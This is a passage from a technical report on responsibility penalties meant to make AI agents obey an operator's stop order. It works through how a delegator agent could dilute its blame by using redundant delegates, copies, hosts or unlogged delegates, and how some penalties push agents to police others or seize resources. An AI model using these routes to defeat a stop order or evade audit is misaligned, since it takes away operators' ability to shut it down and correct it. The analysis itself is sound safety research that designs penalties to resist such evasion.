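| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 5/6 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 1/21 |
| 20 | 1 | 1/20 | 20/21 |

Dilution through necessary links is the lesser problem for the operator, because stopping any one link stops the process. Such plans are also fragile: a chain of 31 links, each failing independently with probability 0.05, works only about 20 per cent of the time.

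But a delegator can combine the two arrangements. Suppose 31 delegates must all approve the plan before 20 others start work, and any one of the 20 can keep the process running. The delegator can make the harm certain only if all 31 approvers have arrived before it, so its share is at most 1/32. Once all 31 have approved, the operator has to stop all 20 workers to end the process. With λ = 10, the delegator's payoff is about 0.18, even after paying for all 51 delegates.

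Outside agents who also cause the harm dilute the delegator's share too. Suppose the delegator itself and n − 1 outside agents each keep the process running. The first agent added in the Shapley ordering makes the harm certain, and each agent is equally likely to be first, so the delegator's share is 1/n. Its degree of responsibility is also 1/n.

The dilution through necessary links disappears if the designers add the delegates' shares to the delegator's own. When no outsiders are involved, these shares total 1, whether the delegates are redundant, necessary or a mixture of approvers and workers. The payoff is then b − λ − cn, as it was for a single order to all the delegates, and a λ just above 0.99 is again enough.

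### Splitting up when outsiders share the blame

Adding the shares is less reliable when some of the blame belongs to outsiders. Suppose the delegator copies itself so that its side has n agents, and there is one outside agent. The outsider may be able to keep the process running alone, like another company's agent with the same aim, or it may be needed for the harm, like a hosting company whose servers the process runs on. The combined share of the delegator's side in each case, calculated for this report, is as follows.

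| The delegator's n agents | Outsider is sufficient alone | Outsider is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | n/(n + 1) | 1/(n + 1) |
| All are necessary | 1/(n + 1) | n/(n + 1) |

Each entry follows from the order of arrival:

- If any agent at all is enough, whoever arrives first makes the harm certain, and n of the n + 1 agents are on the delegator's side.
- If the host is needed and any one copy is enough, the host makes the harm certain unless it arrives first.
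- If all the copies are necessary but the outsider is sufficient alone, the delegator's side makes the harm certain only when the outsider arrives last.
- If everyone is needed, whoever arrives last makes the harm certain.

If the designers treat the delegator and its copies as a single agent before calculating the shares, the result is 1/2 in all four cases, so copying makes no difference.

The hosting company is the most worrying case. With 31 redundant copies, the host bears 31/32 of the blame and the delegator's side bears a combined 1/32. With λ = 10, the delegator's payoff is about 0.38. To stop the process without the host's help, the operator would have to stop all 31 copies.

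### Results from voting and data markets

Researchers have studied the same manoeuvre in settings where a participant wants a larger share. In a weighted voting game, each player has a number of votes, and a group wins if its votes reach a quota. A player's Shapley share in such a game, called the Shapley–Shubik index, is a standard measure of voting power and sometimes determines the player's pay. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2009) credits Yoram Bachrach and Edith Elkind with the first analysis, in 2008, of how this index changes when a player divides its votes among false identities. The four researchers later combined their results.

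Suppose three players have two votes each, and one splits into two players with one vote each. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, show that the effect depends on the quota:

| Votes needed to win | Share before the split | Combined share after it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With a quota of 6, every vote is necessary, so splitting a player in two adds one more necessary player. With a quota of 5, the other two players are still necessary, but either half of the split player is enough, as with redundant copies that depend on a host.

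Aziz and colleagues prove that in a game with t players, splitting in two multiplies a player's share by at least 2/(t + 1) and at most 2t/(t + 1). Both limits also apply to blame when the harm occurs once the agents' contributions reach a threshold. The upper limit is always below 2, so a player seeking payment cannot double its share by splitting, but the lower limit allows a delegator seeking less blame to remove most of its share if many other agents are involved.

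There is no such lower limit when a player splits into more than two. If two players have N votes each and the quota is N + 1, a player that splits into N single-vote players cuts its combined share from 1/2 to 1/(N + 1), as in the case of the needed host.

Finding such a split is unlikely to be difficult in practice. Aziz and colleagues generated random games with 5 to 24 players and tried every way of splitting a player's votes into two whole numbers. In most settings, more than 70 per cent of the splits lowered the player's power. Those splits would help a delegator blamed for its combined share, though they would hurt a player paid according to that share. *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time* (2013) proves that deciding exactly whether a split raises power is computationally hard. Even so, a simple search using estimated shares found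 a split that raised power in over 95 per cent of Aziz and colleagues' games.

*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2021) gives a more reassuring result for one special case. If only one player has more than one vote and it splits completely into single votes, its combined share equals its proportion of the votes, which is at least half of what it could get any other way. For example, suppose a harm takes ten units of work, the delegator supplies ten, and nine outsiders supply one each. The delegator's share is 1 as a single agent and 10/19 after splitting into ten (calculated for this report). Doubling λ would offset a reduction of this size.

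Gafni and colleagues conjecture, with support from experiments, that no combination of splits reduces the big players' combined power by more than half. Even if this is true, it does not protect an individual outsider. In the game with two players of N votes each, the two sides' combined power stays at 1 when one player splits, but nearly all of it passes to the other player. A delegator could shift blame to a host in the same way.

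Data markets bring in exact copies. In such a market, several parties supply data to train a model, and each receives a payment based on how much its data improves the result. A seller can register the same data under several names. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study what this does to the seller's total payment under three rules:

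- **The Shapley value.** The total rises with each copy, towards the value that the seller's data would have had alone.
- **The Banzhaf value.** This averages what a participant adds over all groups of the others, with every group equally likely. The total is unchanged after one copy and then falls towards 0.
- **Leave-one-out.** This pays each participant what the whole group would lose without it. A single copy reduces the total to 0.

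In their example with three sellers, one seller's data is worth 3 alone and less in combination with other data. Under the Shapley value, that seller's payment is 2 without copying and 7/3 with one copy, and it approaches 3 as the number of copies grows. Under the Banzhaf value, the payment is 2 with no copies or one copy, and falls to 1.5 with two (this report's calculation).

Han and colleagues call a payment rule "replication robust" if copying never raises the combined payment to a player and its copies. The Banzhaf and leave-one-out rules meet this condition, but the Shapley value does not. For penalties, the preference is reversed, because a rule under which copies raise the total deters copying, while the "robust" rules let a delegator dilute its blame. Leave-one-out is the same as the but-for test. The Banzhaf value of each of n redundant delegates is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is also what Halpern's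 exponential formula gives (calculated for this report).

In an experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), the extra payment for copying data came out of the honest party's share. The honest party had images of the digits 0 and 8, and the other party had images of 2 and 8 and registered copies of its data. When payments depended on the model's accuracy, the copying party's combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. The paper removes this effect by changing the function used to value each group. Designers of a penalty would want to keep the effect, because a delegator that copied itself would increase its own share of the blame and reduce the share that falls on outsiders.

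But Han and colleagues' data-market result covers only submodular games, in which a participant never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one within it. A game is submodular when every agent is sufficient alone, but not when a host or a delegator is needed, because a delegate then adds nothing by itself and the full value once the needed agent is present. When a host is needed, copying lowers the combined Shapley share, so a designer cannot rely on the result there.

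A result about mergers applies here without this restriction. Aziz and colleagues prove that absorbing other players never reduces a player's Shapley share. Treating delegates as part of the delegator therefore never lowers the delegator's charge below its separate share. The Banzhaf index, which rescales Banzhaf values to add up to 1, has no such guarantee. In a seven-player example, a player's index falls from 0.478 to 0.472 when that player absorbs another.

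Even after merging, outsiders' shares still reduce the delegator's share. If the harm requires all of h independent suppliers, the merged delegator's share is only 1/(h + 1), even though the delegator and each supplier are but-for causes. With λ = 10 and one delegate, routing the plan through ten such suppliers gives the delegator a payoff of about 0.08 (calculated here). The suppliers don't have to know about the plan or want it to succeed.

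Friedenberg and Halpern's adjustment for cost can return some of this blame to the delegator. Suppose the delegator could have refrained at no cost, while a needed host could have prevented the harm only by shutting down its servers, at a cost of 0.8N. Considered alone, the host then has a blameworthiness of 0.2 and the delegator has a blameworthiness of 1. The Shapley shares are 0.1 for the host and 0.9 for the delegator, instead of 1/2 each (calculated for this report). If the host could have shut down the process at little cost but did not know what it was for, the shares stay near 1/2 unless the designers count the effort of finding out as a cost.

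## Tests of contribution that redundancy cannot dilute

All the repairs so far give the delegator a responsibility score and are meant to keep redundancy from shrinking it. Another approach is to drop the score and test only whether an agent contributed to the harm. If one delegate still counts as a contributor after nineteen others join it, the delegator gains nothing by adding them.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

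The best-known test of this kind is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and the legal scholar Richard Wright worked it out in detail. As Halpern states it, an event A is a cause of an outcome if A belongs to a set of events that all occurred and together suffice for the outcome, but would not suffice without A.

Suppose three men push a car off a cliff, and any two are enough to move it. If one of them had stopped, the other two would still have pushed it over, so none of them is a but-for cause. But the first and second man form a sufficient set, and the second could not have moved the car alone, so the first is a cause. The same argument works for the other two. If two more men join in, every pair is still sufficient and needs both its members, so all five are causes.

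The stop order has the same structure (worked here). If n delegates keep the process running and m would be enough, any m of them form a sufficient set in which each is necessary, so every delegate is a cause, however large n is. If the designers charge the delegator a fixed penalty λ for contributing to the harm, its payoff is b − λ − cn, the same as for a single order to all the delegates. In the running example, any λ above 0.99 is enough.

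Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking seem to suffice for her death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright answers that sufficiency also requires Pamela to be alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking suffice either way, because if she is not alive by then, she is already dead. He adds that the test's result, like that of the original definition in his polluter example, can depend on which values the variables may take.

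*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) uses game theory to address the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding individuals responsible for what several people do together. In Beckers's restatement, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its strategy is a necessary element of a set of strategies that guarantees the outcome whatever the remaining agents do, and if it believes that some other strategy would have been less likely to cause the outcome.

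### Contributive responsibility

Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, adapt the causal half of this account to agents that make plans. A joint plan gives every agent a sequence of actions. Agent i has contributive responsibility for a harm if the harm occurs and there is a group J, with i as a member, such that:

- if all the members of J keep to their actions, the harm occurs whatever everyone else does;
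- if only the other members of J keep to theirs, i and the agents outside J could act so that the harm does not occur.

In the car example, the first man is responsible because he and the second form such a group.

Parker and colleagues prove that this notion is complete, meaning that whenever a harm occurs, either it was unavoidable, because it happens under every joint plan, or at least one agent has contributive responsibility for it. The proof starts with the group of all agents, whose actions together fix everything that happens and so guarantee the harm. Agents are then removed one at a time until nobody is left. If the harm was avoidable, the empty group does not guarantee it, so at some step removing an agent ends the guarantee, and that agent is responsible.

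For example, suppose five delegates keep the process running and two would have been enough. After we remove delegates 1, 2 and 3, the other two still guarantee the harm. Removing delegate 4 then ends the guarantee, so delegate 4 is responsible. Each of the other delegates would be picked out in the same way under a different order of removal, so all five are responsible.

The theorem rules out the responsibility gaps that redundancy creates under the but-for test, but it does not determine which agent is responsible. This matters when one agent has arranged what the others do.

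### Plans that could make an agent responsible

An agent choosing a plan does not yet know what the others will do. Parker and colleagues say that it anticipates responsibility for a harm if its plan would make it responsible under some possible actions by the others and some starting state that it cannot rule out. A cautious agent should avoid every such plan.

When planning ahead, the agent can replace the contributive test with the simpler but-for test, or passive responsibility, because any plan that could make it contributively responsible could also make it a but-for cause. If a plan could make agent i contributively responsible, then some group J guarantees the harm with i's help, but the harm can be avoided without i's help. So there is a possible case in which i acts differently, the rest of J act as before, and the harm is avoided. If i instead follows its original plan and everyone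 else acts the same, all of J's actions are in place and the harm occurs. Since i could have prevented it by acting differently, i is a but-for cause.

This removes the advantage of redundancy. With twenty delegates, none is critical, but each must consider the case in which the other nineteen comply with the stop order, where its own action would be critical. Likewise, even if nineteen outside agents are practically certain to keep the process running, the delegator must plan as if they might not.

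The main theorem follows from these two results. If every agent chooses a plan under which it anticipates no passive responsibility for a harm, the harm occurs only if it was unavoidable. Suppose an avoidable harm did occur. By completeness, some agent would have contributive responsibility for it, and that agent should have avoided its plan. The agents do not have to communicate, and none of them needs the power to prevent the harm alone.

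Checking a plan in advance, which is NP-complete, can also be easier than assigning contributive responsibility afterwards. Assigning responsibility may require a search through exponentially many groups, and Parker and colleagues show only that the problem is in a larger complexity class, Σ₂ᵖ.

An agent that avoids all anticipated responsibility has to be extremely cautious. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction. Each car can move or wait at each of two steps, and they collide if both move at once. If the first car plans to move at either step, the second might move at the same time, so the first car's only plan that avoids anticipated responsibility is to wait at both steps (worked out here from their definitions). If both cars follow this rule, they avoid a collision, but neither crosses the junction.

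### Fixed delegates and agents that do not comply

The theorem requires every agent to follow the rule. Suppose that each of twenty delegates independently does so with probability 0.95, and that any one of them can keep the process running. The chance that at least one breaks the rule is then 64 per cent. The delegator's compliance alone is enough to prevent the harm if the delegates cannot act without its order. Otherwise, one disobedient delegate can keep the process running despite a stop order, although that delegate still counts as responsible under the completeness theorem.

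The other important premise is that agents treat all conduct by others as possible. A delegator may have made most of that conduct impossible by building its delegates to behave in one way. Whether the delegator is then responsible depends on how the model represents the delegates. The following results, derived for this report, assume that one delegate is enough to keep the process running and that all of them do so.

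| How the model treats the delegates | Delegator responsible? | Delegates responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that can act only with the delegator's order | Yes | Yes |
| Agents that could also act without it | No | Yes |
| Machinery that carries out the order | Yes | Not agents |
| Machinery already running when the model begins | No | Not agents |

In the second row, one delegate's action already guarantees the harm, so no group needs the delegator's order to guarantee it. The delegator escapes responsibility even if no delegate would have acted without the order. In the fourth row, the harm is unavoidable from the start, so nobody is responsible and the main theorem is trivially true.

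*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* makes this choice explicit through an environment specification, which lists what the agent may assume about the world. Every behaviour that fits the specification counts as possible, however irrational it looks. If a delegator could add "my delegates will keep the process running" to the specification, it would anticipate no responsibility for anything it did next. To prevent this, the designers have to start the model before the delegator creates its first delegate. They also have to treat the delegates it builds as machinery, while leaving open how other agents will behave.

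### Regret and excuses

*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, a later paper by the same three researchers, connects the rule to regret, an older idea in decision theory. Regret is the difference between the result an agent got and the best it could have got, given what the others did. An agent that minimises regret chooses the strategy whose worst possible regret is smallest. The paper proves that the strategies that minimise an agent's anticipated passive responsibility are exactly those that minimise its regret. It compares sets of satisfied and violated values, which may have different priorities, instead of numerical utilities.

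Whether the rule protects the stop order depends on those priorities. Suppose the delegator has two values. It wants the process to stop when the operator orders it to, and it wants its own task finished, which requires its delegate to keep the process running. An outside agent might also keep the process running. The worst regret for each choice, calculated for this report, is as follows.

| Choice | Worst case | Regret |
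|---|---|---|
| Give the order | The outsider complies | The process did not stop, but the task got finished |
| Give no order | The outsider keeps the process running | The task did not get finished, and nothing was gained |

If stopping ranks above the task, the first regret is worse, and the delegator should give no order. If the two rank equally, the first regret is a violation offset by a gain, while the second is a pure loss, so the delegator minimises its regret by defeating the stop order.

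The paper also defines a weaker notion, inexcusable passive responsibility, which excuses an agent if its choice would have turned out better than the proposed alternative had the others acted in some other way. An agent minimises it by choosing a strategy that no other strategy dominates, where a dominating strategy is always at least as good and sometimes better. There is always a strategy that satisfies both standards. But in the example, the delegator has an excuse even when stopping the process ranks first, because the outsider might have kept it running anyway, and then the order would at least have got the task finished. This excuse fails in *Computational Grounding*, which compares strategies only by whether they avoid the harm, because giving no order is never worse for stopping the process.

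### Ignoring beliefs about what others will do

Agents often have good evidence about what others will do, so planning as if anything might happen looks unrealistic. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (Hiller and Heitzig, 2021) nevertheless defends a similar rule for judging responsibility for climate change. It excludes beliefs about how likely other agents are to act, because such beliefs would let an agent evade a justified charge. For example, each soldier in a firing squad can say that somebody else was very likely to shoot, but this should not cancel any soldier's responsibility. The rule still allows probabilities for natural processes, such as how the climate responds to emissions.

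Hiller and Heitzig still obtain a degree of responsibility, in units of probability. They define a scenario as a complete description of what the other agents do and of any facts whose probability is unknown. For each scenario, they take the lowest probability of harm that the agent could still achieve and measure how much the agent's choice raises it. The largest increase across scenarios is the risk the agent took with that choice. The agent's responsibility is the sum of these risks over all its choices.

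Outside agents who also cause the harm do not reduce this figure, because the maximum includes the scenario in which they do not act. With nine reliable outside agents acting at the same time, an order to a reliable delegate scores 1, although its degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's measure is 1/10. Splitting the harm into separate orders does not reduce the total either. If each delegate succeeds with a known probability of 0.5 and the delegator gives ten orders before any delegate acts, the first order adds 0.5, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and so on. The total is about 0.999, which is the probability of the harm. Both examples are this report's own calculations.

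The measure assigns responsibility for risks even when no harm results. In one of Hiller and Heitzig's examples, an agent fires a gun at a victim without knowing whether someone else has loaded it. The shooter is fully responsible even though the gun turns out to be unloaded. But an agent that sees that the harm has already happened takes no risk by adding to it, so a delegator would still have a reason to wait for someone else to defeat the stop order.

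An agent may also face a choice in which every option is risky. Hiller and Heitzig imagine humanity deciding whether to heat the planet without knowing whether an ice age is coming. Their third formula assigns responsibility whatever humanity does. Their fourth counts only the risk above the unavoidable minimum, and assigns none even if the outcome is a catastrophe. Hiller and Heitzig see no reasonable formula that avoids both results. For the stop order, the two formulas produce the same result because giving no order carries no risk.

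### Small contributors and idle backups

A yes-or-no test can assign a trivial contributor as much responsibility as a major one. Suppose a harm takes ten units of work, A supplies nine, and B and C supply one each. A and B together supply enough to cause the harm, but neither does alone, so B is as responsible as A under the test. If A instead supplies ten units, and its only alternative was to supply none, B and C have no responsibility (example worked out for this report).

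The anticipatory version covers even more agents. Parker and colleagues assume that every agent knows what all the others are capable of, so no agent can claim that a harm was unforeseeable. They suggest that a more intuitive notion would require the harm to be reasonably likely, but their model has no probabilities. A hosting company would therefore anticipate responsibility for anything a customer might do with its servers.

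The rule may also require an agent to interfere with others. Parker and colleagues prove that if an agent has a plan that guarantees a good outcome, the plans that avoid anticipated passive responsibility for the bad outcome are exactly those that guarantee the good outcome. An agent that could guarantee that the process stops by locking every other company's agents out of a machine would have to lock them out.

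The tests disagree about standby backups. In a version of Harry Frankfurt's example, Jones poisons Smith. Unknown to Jones, Black was watching and would have manipulated Jones into shooting Smith if Jones had not used the poison. Beckers points out that Braham and van Hees's test counts Black as a cause along with Jones, because Black's strategy guaranteed the death. Beckers treats this as an error because Black never did anything. Contributive responsibility gives the same result for an automatic backup. Whoever arms the backup guarantees that the process keeps running, and is responsible even if the backup never acts (worked here).

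For a responsibility penalty, that "error" may be useful. If the delegator controls both the active delegate and the backups, the choice of test hardly matters, because the delegator's first order caused the harm and adding backups doesn't lower the penalty. But suppose an outside agent keeps the process running and the delegator has 31 backups ready in case that agent fails. The delegator has made the harm practically certain, yet under a test that traces how the harm came about, it incurs no penalty unless the outside agent fails.

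### A degree with a lower limit

Designers who want to assign less responsibility for smaller contributions could exempt anyone who supplied less than, for example, 5 per cent of the work. A delegator could then avoid responsibility by using 25 delegates that supply 4 per cent each. The threshold is safe only if designers first add up all the work the delegator arranged and apply the threshold to the total.

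Beckers offers a way to restore a degree of responsibility. The causal condition uses a stricter version of the NESS test, which links the action to the harm step by step along a path of causes. The action qualifies only if some alternative action would not have caused the harm along the same path or part of it. This handles a case that Halpern's modified definition gets wrong. A gang leader orders the members to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once, each firing a shot that would be enough to kill. Under the modified definition, only the leader is a cause, because the death depends on his decision alone, whereas Beckers's definition counts every member as a cause. Similarly, if a delegator keeps a process running and also orders its delegates to keep it running, the modified definition would not count any of the delegates as a cause.

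If an action also meets the epistemic condition described earlier, its degree of responsibility is the increase in the probability of the harm plus α times any increase in the probability of causing it. In one example, a reliable assassin and a hesitant one both shoot. If the reliable one was expected to shoot with probability 0.95 and the hesitant one with probability 0.05, and α = 1, their degrees of responsibility are 0.95 + 1 = 1.95 and 0.05 + 1 = 1.05 respectively (the figures are this report's own). The hesitant assassin could expect the victim to die anyway, but this reduces only the first term.

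For n separate orders to delegates that each succeed with probability p, the degree of an order that caused the harm is

p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + αp.

The first term is the blameworthiness that fell almost to zero with ten orders, and the second does not depend on n. The comparison below, calculated for this report, uses p = 0.5 and α = 1.

| Orders (n) | Probability of harm | Degree of blame | Blameworthiness | Beckers's degree |
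|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.194 | 0.031 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.501 |

However, the lower limit is αp, and the delegator can keep p small by using many delegates that each rarely succeed. With 300 delegates and p = 0.01, the harm has a probability of 0.95, but each order has a degree of only about 0.01. If each delegate costs 0.001 and λ = 10, the delegator's expected payoff is about 0.55 (calculated here).

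Assessing the delegator's whole course of action closes this route. The degree is then (1 + α) times the probability of the harm, which is 1.90 for the 300 delegates, and the delegator makes a large loss. Outside co-causes can still remove the first term, since a harm that was certain anyway cannot become more likely, but they cannot remove the second if the delegator's own delegates reliably act at the same time as the outsiders. For a plan that is certain to work, the degree therefore stays between α and 1 + α, and a penalty with λα greater than b deters the plan however many other causes there are. Redundancy can reduce the degree by at most half when α = 1 and by at most a tenth when α = 9. But a larger α also makes the measure more like a yes-or-no test, because an agent that made all the difference is penalized only slightly more than one that made none.

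## What a workable penalty for AI agents would need

The repairs that work best against redundancy assess the delegator's whole course of action. To apply one to a real system, designers need to know which agents the delegator created or instructed, and what each of them would have done otherwise. They also need to be able to compute the result and make sure the penalty doesn't encourage the agent to do something else they don't want.

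### Records of who instructed whom

Logs usually show which agent carried out an action, but often not who initiated it. Every action has a responsibility chain, which runs from the agent that executed it back to the party that started the task. *Auditable Agents* proposes two measures of how much of this chain an auditor can recover from the log. Attribution completeness is the fraction of relevant actions for which the whole chain is recoverable. Attribution chain depth is the average number of recoverable links, counting from the executor.

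Suppose twenty delegates each keep the process running on the delegator's order, but the log records only which delegate acted. The auditor then sees twenty unconnected agents and no delegator. Completeness is 0, and the average depth is 1 out of 2.

If the log links only some of the delegates to the delegator, the effect on the penalty depends on which measure of responsibility it uses. The figures below are this report's own calculations. They assume that any one of the twenty delegates is enough to cause the outcome, that all twenty act, and that the auditor mistakes every unlinked delegate for a cause unconnected to the delegator.

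| Delegates linked to the delegator | Attribution completeness | Contributive responsibility | Degree of the whole course of action, or Shapley share with delegates merged | Increase in probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 19 | 95% | Yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | Yes | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0 | 0% | No | 0 | 0 |

If a delegator has twenty delegates and the records fail to link just one of them to it, a penalty based on the increase in probability drops to zero, because the unlinked delegate would apparently have kept the process running anyway. A delegator under that penalty therefore has a reason to keep one delegate off the record. The test of contributive responsibility is much less sensitive to missing records, since a single recorded link is enough to hold the delegator responsible.

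Existing tools recover only part of the delegation chain. *Auditable Agents* describes a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The record identifies the immediate executor and the session, but not the full chain above them. Another tool needs no logs because it embeds a statistical signal in the text each agent generates. In teams of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, this fell to between 22 and 24 per cent, while the alternatives reached at most 4 per cent. Even perfect attribution would show only who wrote a passage, not who ordered it. The researchers built these tools themselves and have not yet run a complete audit of one system.

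The system has to record each order when the delegator gives it, in a form that the delegator cannot alter. Later analysis cannot restore a fact that was never recorded and left no other trace, and signing a log afterwards does not prove that nobody changed it before the signature. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) suggests that keeping such records will be difficult. It rates four types of decision system on six kinds of evidence that an audit needs, and finds that systems with fixed rules can fully supply five of them, while systems of delegating agents can fully supply none. The ratings come from analysis of the designs, not from tests of working systems.

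Even a complete log leaves out what would have happened otherwise. It can show that the delegator set up 31 standby backups, but if the backups stayed idle, it cannot show whether they would have stepped in. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a party's causal contribution as

Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, with the party's decisions removed).

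They accept that nobody can observe this difference directly, and suggest approximating it by replaying a run with changes or disabling components in controlled tests. An auditor can replay copies of a program fairly easily, but another company may not let the auditor rerun its agents.

In their preliminary experiments, monitors read the first part of an agent's run and predicted whether the run would fail, doing considerably better than chance on four sets of tasks. This is evidence that monitors can estimate the first of the two probabilities while there is still time to intervene. It provides little evidence that they can estimate the second, which a responsibility penalty also needs.

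Hu, Huang and colleagues also propose a "non-evasion" condition, under which any party that makes a positive and foreseeable causal contribution must bear some responsibility. Redundant delegates can defeat this condition, as an example worked out for this report shows. Suppose two companies each run a delegate that can keep the process running alone. Each company's contribution is then 0, as it is under the but-for test, so the condition applies to neither. Under their framework, all responsibility passes to institutions such as standards bodies and regulators. If one company runs both delegates, its contribution is 1.

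### Computation with hundreds of delegates

For n interchangeable delegates, the degree of responsibility is 1/(n − m + 1). Real agents may depend on each other in irregular ways, in which case no such formula exists. Chockler and Halpern report that if every variable has two values, computing the degree under the original definition is complete for the class FPᴺᴾ[log n], where n is the size of the input. A polynomial-time program can solve any problem in this class by calling a solver for NP problems about log n times.

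The calls form a binary search for k, the least number of changes that would make the order critical. Each call checks whether a given number of changes or fewer would be enough. With 300 delegates, nine calls are enough, but each may be a hard problem. Chockler and Halpern prove that the solver must handle the harder class Σ₂ᵖ if variables can have more than two values. Neither case has a polynomial-time method unless P = NP.

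An auditor could save work by searching only for orders whose degree is above a threshold, as Chockler suggests for program verification. Suppose the model contains only the actions of 300 delegates and the outcome. To find every action with a degree of at least 1/3, the auditor has to test changes to at most two of the other 299 actions, which makes 44,851 combinations per action. Testing changes to exactly ten of the 300 would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ combinations (calculated here). But the limited search would miss redundant delegates, the most important case here, because each of the 300 would have a degree of only 1/300.

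Calculating Shapley shares directly also takes a lot of computation. Mu and Najib give an algorithm that goes through every group of the other agents and calculates what the agent under assessment adds to each. For a delegator with 300 delegates, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, groups. The algorithm needs only an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the game's description, but that description can itself be very large. A plain table with one row for each combination of 300 yes-or-no actions would have 2³⁰⁰ rows.

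Two shortcuts, both worked out here, make the delegator's share easier to compute. If the delegates are interchangeable, the probability depends only on how many of them are in the group and whether the delegator is in it. For 300 delegates, that leaves 602 cases. Otherwise, the auditor can draw random orders of arrival and average what the delegator adds to the probability in each. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 18,400 orders put the estimate within 0.01 of the true share with a probability of 95 per cent, whatever the number of delegates. With λ = 10, an error within that limit changes the penalty by at most 0.1.

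Merging the delegates with the delegator removes most of the computation. With ten outside suppliers, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups of suppliers to consider. A penalty on the increase in the probability of harm needs only two estimates, one with the delegator's orders and one without. Computation is therefore a serious obstacle mainly for measures that assess every delegate separately. For the other measures, getting a model that correctly predicts what all the agents would have done is harder than doing the computation.

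### Charging for the harm itself

Designers could avoid both problems by penalizing the agent for the harm itself, regardless of its share of responsibility. The agent receives a penalty of λ whenever the stop order fails, so its expected penalty is λ times the probability of the harm. The operator only has to check whether the process stopped, without tracing the chain of delegation or using a counterfactual model.

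If n unreliable delegates make the harm occur with probability P, the delegator's payoff is (b − λ)P − cn, where b is its gain from the harm, λ is the penalty if the harm occurs, and c is the cost of each delegate. When λ exceeds b, every additional delegate lowers the payoff, so redundancy no longer helps.

But the penalty now also applies to harms that others cause. Suppose an outside agent will keep the process running with probability 0.1 unless the delegator blocks that agent's access to the machine, which reduces the delegator's payoff by 0.2. With b = 1, c = 0.01 and λ = 10, the delegator has the following expected payoffs (calculated for this report).

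| Basis of the penalty | Do nothing | Give 32 separate orders | Shut out the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree of blame of a single order | 0.10 | **0.37** | −0.20 |
| Increase in probability over giving no orders | **0.10** | −8.32 | −0.20 |
| Probability of the harm | −0.90 | −9.32 | **−0.20** |

The delegator chooses differently under each penalty. The diluted penalty allows the harm, the penalty on the increase makes the delegator not interfere with anyone, and the penalty on the harm itself makes it police the outside agent. It would give up as much as (λ − b) × 0.1 = 0.9 to do so. Even if the outside agent had only one chance in a hundred of defeating the order, the delegator would give up as much as 0.09 to prevent it, enough to use nine delegates as guards.

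A responsibility penalty was supposed to limit the agent's own conduct without making it prevent harm by anyone else. An agent with that broader job may lock out other companies' programs, watch their users, or seize resources in case it needs them later. It may do so on slight suspicion, since it doesn't bear the harm it causes others.

The designers can weaken this incentive by setting λ only slightly above b. With λ = 1.1, giving orders is still unprofitable, and shutting out the other agent is worth only 0.01. However, this requires a good estimate of what the agent gains from the harm. The penalty would not deter an agent whose gain is actually 1.5, and an agent that gains nothing would have the full penalty as an incentive to police others.

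The penalty on the increase performs best in the table, but one unrecorded delegate, or one outside agent that is certain to defeat the order, can still cancel the penalty.

### Impact penalties and subagents

Researchers have tried a related approach, the impact penalty, which penalizes an agent for how much it changes the world, or its own power over the world, compared with a baseline. Adding redundant delegates does not divide this penalty, because it is not based on shares of responsibility. But the robot in Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* escapes its penalty by building a single subagent. How much of the penalty an agent can escape this way depends on the baseline.

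One baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. An agent that does nothing therefore receives no penalty, whatever its subagent is doing, so if it can build the subagent without penalty, it can avoid the penalty entirely. In the stop-order case, this baseline would not penalize a delegator that sat idle while the delegates it had already built kept the process running.

Another baseline is the world in which the agent never acted. A penalty using this baseline does constrain what the subagent brings about, but it can fail to limit the combined power of the agent and subagent. Armstrong concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger than this kind of penalty allows, but not weaker. Subagents therefore weaken a penalty meant to keep the agent from gaining power much more than one meant to preserve options. He says the problem arises because the penalty depends on what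 the agent itself could do in future. The agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own future actions, and a subagent is just a convenient way to do this.

One commenter on the post compared subagents to children. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, responsibility depends on Carl's age and many other factors, so the commenter expected a robust penalty to need a similarly complex account of responsibility. Alex Turner, who developed one of the penalties Armstrong examines, disagreed, replying that simple measures already work in complex environments and that responsibility is a "red herring" in measuring impact.

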